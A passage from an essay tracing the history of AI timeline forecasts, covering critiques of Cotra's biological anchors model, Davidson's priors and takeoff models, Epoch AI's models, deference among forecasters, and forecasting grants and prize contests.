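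Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He argued that computing power deserved the most attention in a forecast because it also helped researchers find better methods. Christiano offered evidence from computer chess. Modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have made that computation far more than 1,000 times cheaper. But he admitted that software mattered more than hardware if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs can't reach it at any practical cost. This supports Yudkowsky's objection, since transformative AI is also a level that nobody has reached.

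Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for his claim that the date was too late, because if the anchors contain no information, they can't show which way the forecast is wrong. He acknowledged this by claiming separately that the method was nearly uninformative and that Cotra's dates looked too late given his own picture of AI. He expected future methods to learn less like evolution, which finds things by chance, and more like a child, who learns a lot from each experience. He also thought AI could need less computation than a brain, which uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, though the possibility of a better design doesn't show when people will find it.

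### How easily a model can give 2050

Yudkowsky also suggested a psychological explanation for Cotra's date. According to "Platt's Law", named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra had. Yudkowsky wondered what "tunable underdetermined parameters" had allowed the model to match the law so well.

The evidence for the law is mixed. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the debate, fitted a line to AI Impacts' collection of predictions, and the line put AI more than 30 years after 2020. When he removed every prediction later than 2100, the median wait was 25 years. He called that cut-off arbitrary.

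Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* shows how easy such tuning can be. He imagines a Victorian who thinks a ship could travel through space if it were as big as the Moon. By Alexander's rough figures, the largest ship of 1858 needed about 10.8 more doublings in length. Ships had recently doubled in 15 years, but the Victorian rounds this up to 18 and gets 2052. Using 15 years would have given 2020, so this reasonable-looking adjustment moved the forecast by 32 years.

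Alexander then changed several inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at once, and her median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is limited evidence that the model is stable, because his changes pushed the date in both directions and large effects can cancel out. He brought it forward by giving the lifetime anchor more weight and assuming faster algorithmic progress, but pushed it back by assuming slower hardware progress, slower economic growth and a much lower limit on spending. Kokotajlo got a very different date by making changes that mostly pushed it in the same direction.

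### Karnofsky's defence of the model as a bound

Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI in the way the model described. He also accepted that the model leaves out things certain to matter, such as the difficulty of finding training data. Kokotajlo had compared the model favourably to a climate model, but Karnofsky contrasted the two because climate models try to include every major influence.

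He valued Cotra's model because it put a rough limit on how late AI was likely to arrive. By about 2060, developers should be able to afford enormous amounts of trial and error with models larger than a brain. If they found a cheaper method first, AI would come sooner.

Yudkowsky answered that this works only if the expensive method would succeed at all. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to human size, would stop improving not far beyond its existing level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design, with decades of further innovation, would probably succeed. Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, sides with Cotra on scaling and says that most challenges to her assumptions turned out to be wrong.

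An upper bound on the date also helps less in estimating the chance that AI arrives early. If AI is likely by 2060 at the latest, the chance by 2036 could still be 5% or 40%. Karnofsky put it at no less than 10%, the same minimum he had given in 2016. He relied on the scenarios where the anchors that require less compute are right, and on the possibility that profits from AI would speed up investment. This probability, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy's priorities, therefore still depended on judgments about how to weight the anchors.

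Karnofsky did make one adjustment toward later dates. He said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most subjects would mean a probability of 60–65%. He lowered it to 50% in this case because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he said that Cotra made a similar but smaller adjustment.

### Whether evolution sets an upper limit

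Nuño Sempere, by contrast, suggested in 2022 that the limit might be too low. Cotra's estimate for evolution counted only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Sempere argued that developers would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in to repeat evolution. He couldn't say how much computation this would add. A world as simple as the video game Minecraft would need almost none by comparison, but one as detailed as the Earth might add many orders of magnitude.

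Kokotajlo calculated that less than half of Cotra's figure for nervous systems was enough computation to give every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface a high-end graphics card. Giving one to each nematode would take about seven more orders of magnitude, though he doubted the worms mattered that much. He added that the evolution anchor hardly affected anyone's timeline. Another commenter complained that Kokotajlo had defended the limit and then, when challenged, called it unimportant.

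Sempere suggested that most people change their forecasts only slightly, by between 0.1% and 10%. He also asked whether the flaw showed that people had looked harder for arguments that AI would come early than for arguments that it would come late, and how closely anyone had checked Open Philanthropy's reports.

### Which came first, the model or the intuition

Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo returned to the subject in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2025 post. Kokotajlo recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why, if the method could give either 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that "the intuition comes first" and the search for suitable parameters comes afterwards.

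Kokotajlo didn't think he had fit the model to his intuitions. He remembered that working with it had changed them, though he said it was hard to be sure. He readily agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that his own still played a central role. He was relying on memory, and a dated record of his median from before he opened the spreadsheet could help settle the matter.

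In 2021, Karnofsky had cited similar differences as evidence against Yudkowsky's suspicion. His own median was about 40 years away, and he knew several people who had read the same report and arrived at 15 years or less, so the model clearly allowed different dates. But we would also expect such differences if readers chose inputs that matched their existing opinions.

### A thirty-year spread

These disagreements rule out one simple version of the charge, that the community had agreed on a date and built a model to justify it. Kokotajlo's median was about 2030, Cotra's 2050 and Karnofsky's 2060. In 2022 Cotra moved hers to 2040, roughly the date Kokotajlo had reached in a conservative calculation the year before.

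However, a bias they all shared would not show up in the spread. Suppose three forecasters would have chosen 2050, 2070 and 2080 without bias, but a common influence took 20 years off each date. They would publish 2030, 2050 and 2060, which still span 30 years.

A better check would be whether the debate included people who thought transformative AI was unlikely this century. Karnofsky could sympathise with someone who put the chance of it by 2100 at one in three, but found it hard to understand anyone who put it lower. In a 2022 email to the economist Tyler Cowen, he wrote that the biological anchors analysis pointed to transformative AI this century however one ran it. Barnett challenged this on Twitter, and in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* Karnofsky stood by nearly everything in the email. Yet the sceptical weighting that Cotra had called understandable gives a median date at the end of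 the century or later.

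## Later models from Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI, 2020–2025

The year after Cotra's report, Open Philanthropy published Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which put the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cotra's model had given about 20% and 78% for transformative AI by the same dates. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. His figures are much lower partly because this is a harder target than Cotra's, but also because he deliberately left out some evidence.

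### A forecast from past failure

Davidson imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year they learn only how much work has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asked what they should believe by 2021.

His method treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. If the first attempt had a 1 in N chance and n attempts have since failed, the chance for the next one is:

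1 / (N + n/v)

The number v controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate, and Davidson mostly set it to 1. In that case, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m / (N + n + m − 1). With 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 years to go until the end of 2036, the formula gives:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2021 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 66 | 20% |
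| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for someone who knows nothing about the subject. Davidson rejected it because it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. He preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. At that value, 64 years of failure hardly change the estimate, because success in that time was unlikely anyway.

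Davidson chose this range by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement, including famous mathematical conjectures and technologies that changed how people work. One comparison used 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects, which took a median of 75 years. Taken alone, that median implies a first-year chance of about 1 in 76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the median leaves out projects that nobody has finished. Davidson called all his comparisons fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

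He then counted attempts by the total amount of AI research and by the computation used for the largest AI systems. Because he expected both to grow quickly, these methods gave 8% and 15% by 2036. He gave each of these methods and the count by years an initial weight of 30%, and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. The combined result was 8%, double the result from counting years alone, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%.

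Davidson also wrote that he sometimes limited the inputs based on what probability seemed reasonable to him for a given year. This is the input filter described earlier, except that he disclosed it. Whatever its effect, his central estimate was slightly below the 10% minimum that Karnofsky had claimed for the same year.

The two figures are compatible because Davidson intended his as a starting point for people to adjust with evidence about AI itself. He thought it was too high for the next few years, since existing systems were far from AGI. One safety researcher later complained that funders gave the report far too much weight. The researcher argued that the same reasoning would have made passing the Turing test look unlikely, though language models had since passed it.

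Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) summarises Davidson's report as giving a 10% chance of AGI only by around 2044, with a median after 2100. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to publish a forecast with a very late median. However, the report also defended Open Philanthropy's earlier belief. Davidson concluded that decades of failure are not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and that anyone who puts the chance below about 5% must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

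### Extrapolating economic growth

David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, approached the question through economic history. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted a growth model to estimates of world output going back about 12,000 years. In models of this type, a larger economy supports more people and more invention, which make it grow faster. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For example, after a doubling that took 19 years, the next would take nine and a half and the one after that less than five, and all the later doublings would fit into the next 19 years.

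Roodman's model gave a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite. He didn't believe this would happen, and took the result as a sign that the model left something out. When he added natural resources that production could use up, the modeled economy could collapse instead. The model doesn't include AI, so it is at most evidence that very fast growth has precedents.

Recent data fit this pattern badly. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* calculates doubling times from Roodman's figures:

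| World output finished doubling in | Years the doubling took |
|---|---|
| 1820 | 223 |
| 1870 | 83 |
| 1913 | 33 |
| 1940 | 31 |
| 1962 | 26 |
| 1977 | 15 |
| 2000 | 23 |
| 2019 | 19 |

Growth accelerated enormously in the 19th century but has not accelerated since the 1970s. A curve fitted to thousands of years of history predicts explosive growth this century, while one fitted to only the last few decades predicts steady growth, so choosing the long history moves the date much earlier. Roodman had a reason to choose it, since a model fitted in 1700 to the previous few decades would have missed the Industrial Revolution, but the data don't show which period is the better guide.

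The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson found it plausible that AI able to replace workers in most jobs could raise this rate tenfold by 2100, according to Open Philanthropy's summary. In the older growth models, output stops feeding back into invention once rising incomes no longer lead people to have more children. The feedback returns if people can use the extra output to build AI workers.

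The main doubt is whether some essential work would stay slow. If AI did everything except construction, for instance, the pace of construction could limit the whole economy. Open Philanthropy published economists' reviews of the report, some of them sceptical, along with their exchanges with Davidson. The report examines what would happen after such AI arrives and doesn't forecast when it will arrive, but it matters for Cotra's forecast because she defined transformative AI by its effect on growth.

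### The compute-centric takeoff model

Davidson's next model combined the growth theory with biological anchors. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. He weighted tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. He estimated that automating 20% of this work would add about $10 trillion a year to the $100 trillion world economy. He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary.

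Davidson's best guess was that training AI capable of full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. For his main simulations, he used Cotra's probability distribution with two changes. He assumed that AGI would need ten times as much training computation as transformative AI, which moves the date later. He also cut from 10% to 4% the chance that even as much computation as evolution used would be too little, which moves the date earlier.

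He then estimated how much less computation would be enough for 20% of tasks. He settled on four orders of magnitude less, or 10³² FLOP, though anything from one order to eight seemed plausible to him. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be needed to cover the difference, which suggests five orders. A comparison with brains suggested only two orders. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, and by "extrapolating heroically" he got 120 extra points from a brain ten times larger. Both analogies are loose, and the second assumes that AI would improve at every task together, as a person might, although an AI can be excellent at some tasks and useless at others.

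**The speed of crossing it.** Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

He assumed that once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, the world would "wake up" to its value and invest much more. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run would then triple each year until it reached a limit, and research spending would also rise. Past data suggested that each doubling of total spending to date on chip research had produced about five doublings in FLOP per dollar, and that each doubling of total spending on algorithm research had produced about one and a quarter doublings in algorithmic efficiency.

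AI that automates some research speeds up the rest. If it does half the tasks in chip design, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the rate of work. Many copies of the AI can also do far more of the automated half than people used to, but the human half then limits the overall rate. Davidson's best guess was that automating 20% of tasks would multiply output by 1.25 to 2, automating half would multiply it by 2 to 8, and automating 75% would multiply it by 4 to 64, so most of the acceleration comes near the end. In his simulations, algorithms typically take 2.9 years to double in quality a decade before full automation and about ten weeks in the final year.

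His estimates of the time from 20% to 100% changed as he added these parts:

| Calculation | Years |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at half an order a year, with no automated research | 8 |
| The same, with more obstacles to investment | 12 |
| The same, with automated research | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The last figure is lower partly because Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

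### Which choices moved the date

Davidson's main simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive work, ten years before the date he gives for biological anchors. A straight line between his 20% and 50% points gives a probability of about 30% by 2036, three times Karnofsky's 2016 minimum. The model's results vary slightly between versions, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045.

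Davidson published estimates for several of the choices behind this difference. The figures for the two changes to Cotra's distribution are rough calculations from his results.

| Choice | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Early AI speeds up research and economic growth | About 6 years earlier |
| Spending on training grows faster than Cotra assumed | About 2 years earlier |
| AI can make up for less training by running for longer | About 5 years earlier |
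| Algorithms double in quality every 2.5 years, not every 1–2 | 2–5 years later |
| AGI costs ten times as much to train as transformative AI | About 2 years later |
| Only a 4% chance that evolution's computation is too little | Up to 3 years earlier |
| No delays from deployment, gathering data or moving workers to new tasks | Earlier |

Most of these moved the date earlier, and by more than the others moved it later. The first, including automated research, is hard to call a bias, because leaving it out would mean assuming that AI able to do much of the world's work contributes nothing to AI research. Omitting delays is more questionable. Davidson acknowledged the omission and made his personal estimate of takeoff about 30% longer to allow for the delays and for other work the model ignored. He also thought AI might improve in a sudden jump, so he raised the chance of a takeoff lasting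 less than a year by about ten percentage points.

Davidson kept Cotra's slow figure for algorithmic progress and called it conservative. An expectation of early AI doesn't explain this choice. The two models share this assumption and most of the training distribution, so Davidson's 2043 isn't independent support for Cotra's 2050.

Davidson wrote that the work had raised his probability of AGI by 2060, because AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy might need far less training than AGI would, and could then help build AGI.

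### The published sensitivity results

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Epoch AI wrote the project's code, ran its simulations and built a website where readers can change the inputs. Epoch AI also varied each input between Davidson's "conservative" and "aggressive" values while holding the others fixed, an analysis it called "superficial".

Davidson used the results to rank the inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff. The training requirement came first and the gap second, followed by how much research slows when many people work in parallel, and how much each increase in research effort improves algorithms. An input can affect the date of AGI differently. A smaller gap makes takeoff faster, but it delays AGI if the requirement for full automation stays the same, because useful AI then arrives later and has less time to help with research.

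For dates, he compared three scenarios with the corresponding forecasts from biological anchors:

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Biological anchors | Takeoff model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the compute required to train AGI a millionfold delays its arrival by 19 years in Cotra's model but only 12 in Davidson's. A sceptic who thinks training AGI needs an enormous amount of compute therefore gets an earlier date from the newer model than they might expect. This is partly because the gap between helpful AI and AGI widens from three orders of magnitude to six, so helpful AI appears long before AGI.

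One critic found another reason in the code, which uses the gap between the training requirements for automating 20% and 100% of tasks to calculate the requirement for the easiest tasks. Suppose a reader raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³². The program then lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks by more than a factor of ten, and the simulated world wakes up to AI about two and a half years sooner. But a higher requirement for the hardest tasks does not imply a lower one for the easiest. A reader who only changes the inputs on the website would not find this problem, because it is part of the model's structure.

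Davidson also ran a second full set of simulations with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, because he knew that some people's estimates were well below 10³⁶. The median date moved from 2043 to 2034, and takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Linear interpolation between the published percentiles gives a chance of a little under 60% by 2036.

The website has no matching set of simulations centred on a higher requirement. Davidson may simply have been answering the critics he heard from. The safety researcher who complained about the funders guessed that most colleagues would put the requirement within two orders of magnitude of 10³¹, and worried that Open Philanthropy expected AGI two or three times further away than they did. This was an impression, not a survey result. If it is right, the community was pressing Davidson toward an earlier date than the one he published, and he resisted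 that pressure in his main results. Outside sceptics, who would have wanted simulations centred on a higher requirement, had less influence on what he tested.

In 2025, another researcher reran the model, replacing its growth in effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year, with Epoch AI's newer estimate of about 12-fold. This alone moved full automation from around 2040 to late 2034. When the researcher also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research, the date became 2028. After allowing for a range of assumptions and a slowdown in spending, they gave 2030 as an average. The growth estimate rests on data, but the 2.5% figure is a guess, and on its own it moved the date eight years, more than the growth estimate did.

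### A model from before ChatGPT

Davidson released the draft report on 23 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, but someone who had been heavily involved in the engineering said it was essentially finished before ChatGPT's release. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's 2025 post, they recalled that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by at least December 2021, and that he then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results.

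This is a participant's memory several years later, but it is believable because nobody could have built and reviewed a model of this size in eight weeks. It suggests that staff were developing the argument for faster progress while Cotra's median of 2050 was still the organisation's best-known forecast, though it doesn't show what date the spreadsheet gave in 2021.

In the acknowledgements, Davidson credits Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas and thanks Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky for feedback, along with a few academic economists, such as Anton Korinek. The reviewers disagreed strongly about dates, but most of them already thought the question was worth years of work.

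### Epoch AI's Direct Approach and GATE

Epoch AI also built its own models. In 2023 its researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published the Direct Approach, which uses measurements of language models instead of comparisons with the brain. A language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as developers train it with more computation. Barnett and Besiroglu asked how small these errors must become before a judge can't tell a long passage by the model from one by a person. A model that can produce a convincing scientific paper, for example, should be able to do much of a scientist's work.

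As a simplified example, suppose each word raises a perfect judge's odds that a machine wrote the text by 0.1% on average. The judge then needs about 4,600 words to reach odds of 100 to 1. If a real person needs ten times as much text, the model can pass for human for about 46,000 words.

Making the model convincing over a passage ten times as long requires errors one-tenth the size, which takes about six and a half orders of magnitude more computation under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022. So the Direct Approach still depends on a judgment about how long a task AI must handle, much as Cotra's model depended on the horizon length. Barnett and Besiroglu treated their result as an upper limit because AI might do useful work without imitating people so closely, which could only make the date earlier. But the date could also be later, because predicting finished papers may not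 teach a model to do the months of experiments behind them.

The default settings, combined with forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms, gave a median in the early 2030s. In a discussion that year, Barnett centred his own estimate of the training requirement on 10³² FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Davidson's estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP was for 2020 algorithms, but three years of progress at his assumed rate would lower it by less than half an order of magnitude. The two estimates therefore differed by a factor of several thousand, though both researchers had worked with Epoch AI's data and tools.

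In 2025, Epoch AI published GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Davidson had admitted that his own model used "hacky assumptions" about how investment would change once the world recognized AI's importance. GATE addresses this weakness by modeling investors who look ahead and choose how much to spend on chips and AI research instead of on consumption or other capital. Increases in effective compute automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. Investing too quickly adds costs, which stops investors from buying everything at once.

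With its default settings, GATE implied that investors should already have been spending trillions of dollars a year on AI, far more than they were. The model can't show whether investors were underestimating AI or the settings were too favourable to it, because users still have to supply the amount of effective compute that full automation requires. Epoch AI offered GATE as a tool for exploring scenarios, so its dates are less of a forecast than Cotra's or Davidson's.

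### Disagreement inside Epoch AI

Ege Erdil helped build GATE and gave Davidson feedback on his takeoff report, but he expected advanced AI much later than many of his colleagues did. In a written discussion in November 2023, he, Cotra and Kokotajlo gave median estimates of when AI could do at least 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil still argued that timelines were long, though his median for AI able to replace remote workers had moved up to about 2045.

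He thought that AI's success at mathematics and programming was weak evidence about abilities that evolution had refined for much longer, such as perception and acting sensibly over long periods. He also doubted that automated researchers could speed up AI very much, because they would still need chips for experiments. Davidson included a limit of this kind in his model, but assumed it was weak enough for research to accelerate sharply. Barnett worked at the same organisation with the same data on chips and algorithms, but expected AI far sooner.

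Someone could therefore belong to Epoch AI, accept its measurements and still have a median forecast decades away. Researchers disagreed about questions that couldn't be settled by the measurements, mainly how difficult the remaining tasks are and how much automated research can achieve without more experiments. They disagreed less about whether AI would eventually transform the economy. In a 2023 review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu found it plausible that AI would bring explosive growth but didn't think anyone should be highly confident of it.

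## Deference and prize money, 2021–2023

Erdil and Barnett had each worked out their own date, but Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, told effective altruists that asking about timelines had become fashionable while few of the people who answered had formed their own view. He suspected that the community's knowledge of the subject came from perhaps ten people, and that everyone else was treating repetitions of those people's dates as new evidence.

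### When many estimates count as few

An information cascade happens when people copy the answers they have heard instead of adding their own evidence. Suppose people announce in turn whether AI will come early or late. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own clue.

The first two people say "early". The third person's clue points to "late", but two clues against one still favour "early", so "early" is the sensible answer. Everyone afterwards is in the same position. After a hundred matching answers, a listener who started at 50% still has only the first two people's clues to go on, and should put the chance of "early" at about 84%. If AI will come late, there is at least a 9% chance that the first two clues are both wrong and everybody follows them.

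Real forecasters usually copy each other only in part. Statisticians describe this with the correlation between their errors, written ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n equally reliable estimates each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be worth as much:

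effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as about 1.2 independent estimates (10 / 8.2). Asking more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation between errors | Ten estimates count as | A hundred estimates count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
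| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Agreement alone doesn't prove that errors are correlated, since people may all have read the evidence well. Nobody can measure the errors in AI timelines until the AI arrives, so the true correlation between them, ρ, is unknown.

One commenter on Clarke's post recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. They believed it because smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen opinions had added little evidence to his.

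Another commenter thought technical arguments could hide the copying. Someone who hears an AI timeline and a technical reason for it may believe the reason persuaded them when they mostly trusted the speaker.

A cascade can spread a late date as easily as an early one. In an earlier forum argument, someone objected when Kokotajlo called 20 years a long timeline, and worried that short timelines were spreading by cascade without a solid public defence. Kokotajlo replied that cascades were a main reason people's timelines weren't shorter. He had polled readers of his thought experiment about extra computing power, and they gave earlier dates when going by their own impressions than when they allowed for other people's opinions. He also said that people with medians under 15 years often kept quiet. He called both pieces of evidence weak.

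### Whom forum users trusted

Clarke used his post to advertise a survey that anyone could answer, which asked people whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong replied.

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported that respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own independent impression, and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone further down. Cotra therefore had at least roughly four times as many mentions as most of the sources in the lowest group, though Clarke noted that Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, arguably didn't quite fit in that group. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices changed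 the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Clarke also grouped the people whose views rested on similar assumptions. He put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report into an Open Philanthropy cluster, and Yudkowsky and MIRI into another. Cotra had more mentions than the whole MIRI cluster.

The respondents had chosen to take part, and Clarke warned that they probably didn't represent forum users, let alone everyone who acted on AI timelines. The question also didn't measure how much weight people gave to each name. Someone who put Cotra first might have adopted her date or moved their own a few years toward it.

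Clarke thought some people had named themselves because it was "cool to say you have inside views", so the large number who did so may not show that deference was limited. One respondent later admitted that they might have done this, when they were really confused, disagreed with other people's methods, and had picked up beliefs from those around them. They felt strongly influenced by Cotra's dates of 2040 and 2050 and by Kokotajlo's five to seven years, though they would have given both forecasts less weight if they were reading them for the first time.

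Even people who sincerely claim an independent view might not be very independent. Clarke's example of clear reporting was someone who spends half an hour putting their numbers into biological anchors and gets a median of 2030. That person chooses the inputs but takes the model's structure from Cotra, including any omissions. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones.

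A third commenter on the 2022 post described the opposite error, "anti-deference", in which a community becomes more confident that AGI is near because a critic it doesn't respect, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, denies it. The commenter thought effective altruists might be ignoring whole fields, including cognitive science and the history of technology, because few people in those fields belonged to their circle.

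The survey is consistent with Clarke's suspicion that a few people supplied most of the dates, but it doesn't show that deference made those dates earlier. Anyone who copied Cotra in October 2022 would have said about 2040, which was later than Kokotajlo's date and earlier than most sceptics expected.

### Who paid for the forecasts

Money could also have made forecasts more alike. A funder of AI safety work might prefer forecasts that AI will arrive early, since they make its grants look urgent. Open Philanthropy had already tied one of its priorities to a 10% chance that AI would arrive by 2036, and it was a major funder of organisations that produced AI forecasts or the data behind them.

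Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, from the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gives one purpose of a 2022 grant as better planning for "mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". Another recipient was the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His tournaments identified superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. These were the largest grants:

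| Recipient | Date | Amount | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| FRI | December 2022 | $6,305,675 | Open Philanthropy |
| FRI | February 2025 | $10,080,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | June 2022 | $1,960,000 | Open Philanthropy |
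| Epoch AI | April 2023 | $6,922,565 | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | February 2025 | $4,132,488 | Good Ventures |

Open Philanthropy also gave FRI $1,071,000 for a panel of experts to forecast AI progress. Its smaller grants included $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI and $60,000 to analyse data on forecasting accuracy. It gave Epoch AI a further $188,558 for "worldview investigations" about AI. All these grants add up to about $42 million.

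Forecasters who depend on this money have a reason to avoid displeasing the funder, but the grants don't show that anyone changed a forecast date. Erdil gave his 40-year median while working at Epoch AI. FRI published forecasts from superforecasters who were much more sceptical than Open Philanthropy's staff, and FRI's next large grant was bigger than the one before.

A funder can also influence which questions people study without changing the answers. If forecasters can get paid more easily to predict AI than other topics, AI will get more attention even if every forecast is honest. This became a more direct concern in 2026. Coefficient Giving says its Forecasting Fund has been inactive since 30 March, and that it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

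### The Future Fund's prize

The Future Fund, another funder, gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022, it offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that moved its probabilities about AI far enough. The team wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) that its interest in AI might be "a misguided sideshow", and that finding this out would change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. A funder that cares where its money goes therefore has a reason to want accurate dates, even if it hopes for a particular answer.

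Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, supplied the starting probabilities:

| Claim | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Catastrophe from losing control of AI, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

The rules made it somewhat easier to win by arguing for later dates. Lowering a probability from 20% to 10% divides the odds by 2.25, while raising it to 45% multiplies them by about 3.3. On the question of AGI by 2100, only arguments for a lower probability could win.

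Entrants still had to persuade the people whose views they were attacking. Beckstead and colleagues accepted that outsiders might doubt whether a team that had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. As a check, they planned to have a panel of superforecasters independently review some entries and recommend extra prizes.

Beckstead's explanation of his 20% shows how estimates can be correlated. He cited Carlsmith on the brain's computation, Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and Cotra on the computation AGI might need, and said he relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports because they were good and he knew them well. Treating the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy as separate sources would therefore count much of the same work twice. Beckstead also said he had held some of these beliefs for a long time, so the reports may have given him better arguments for what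 he already thought.

FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead then wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Ten days after the bankruptcy, Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a smaller replacement contest, partly so that entrants wouldn't have wasted their work. Essays could address either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. Judges gave two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts.

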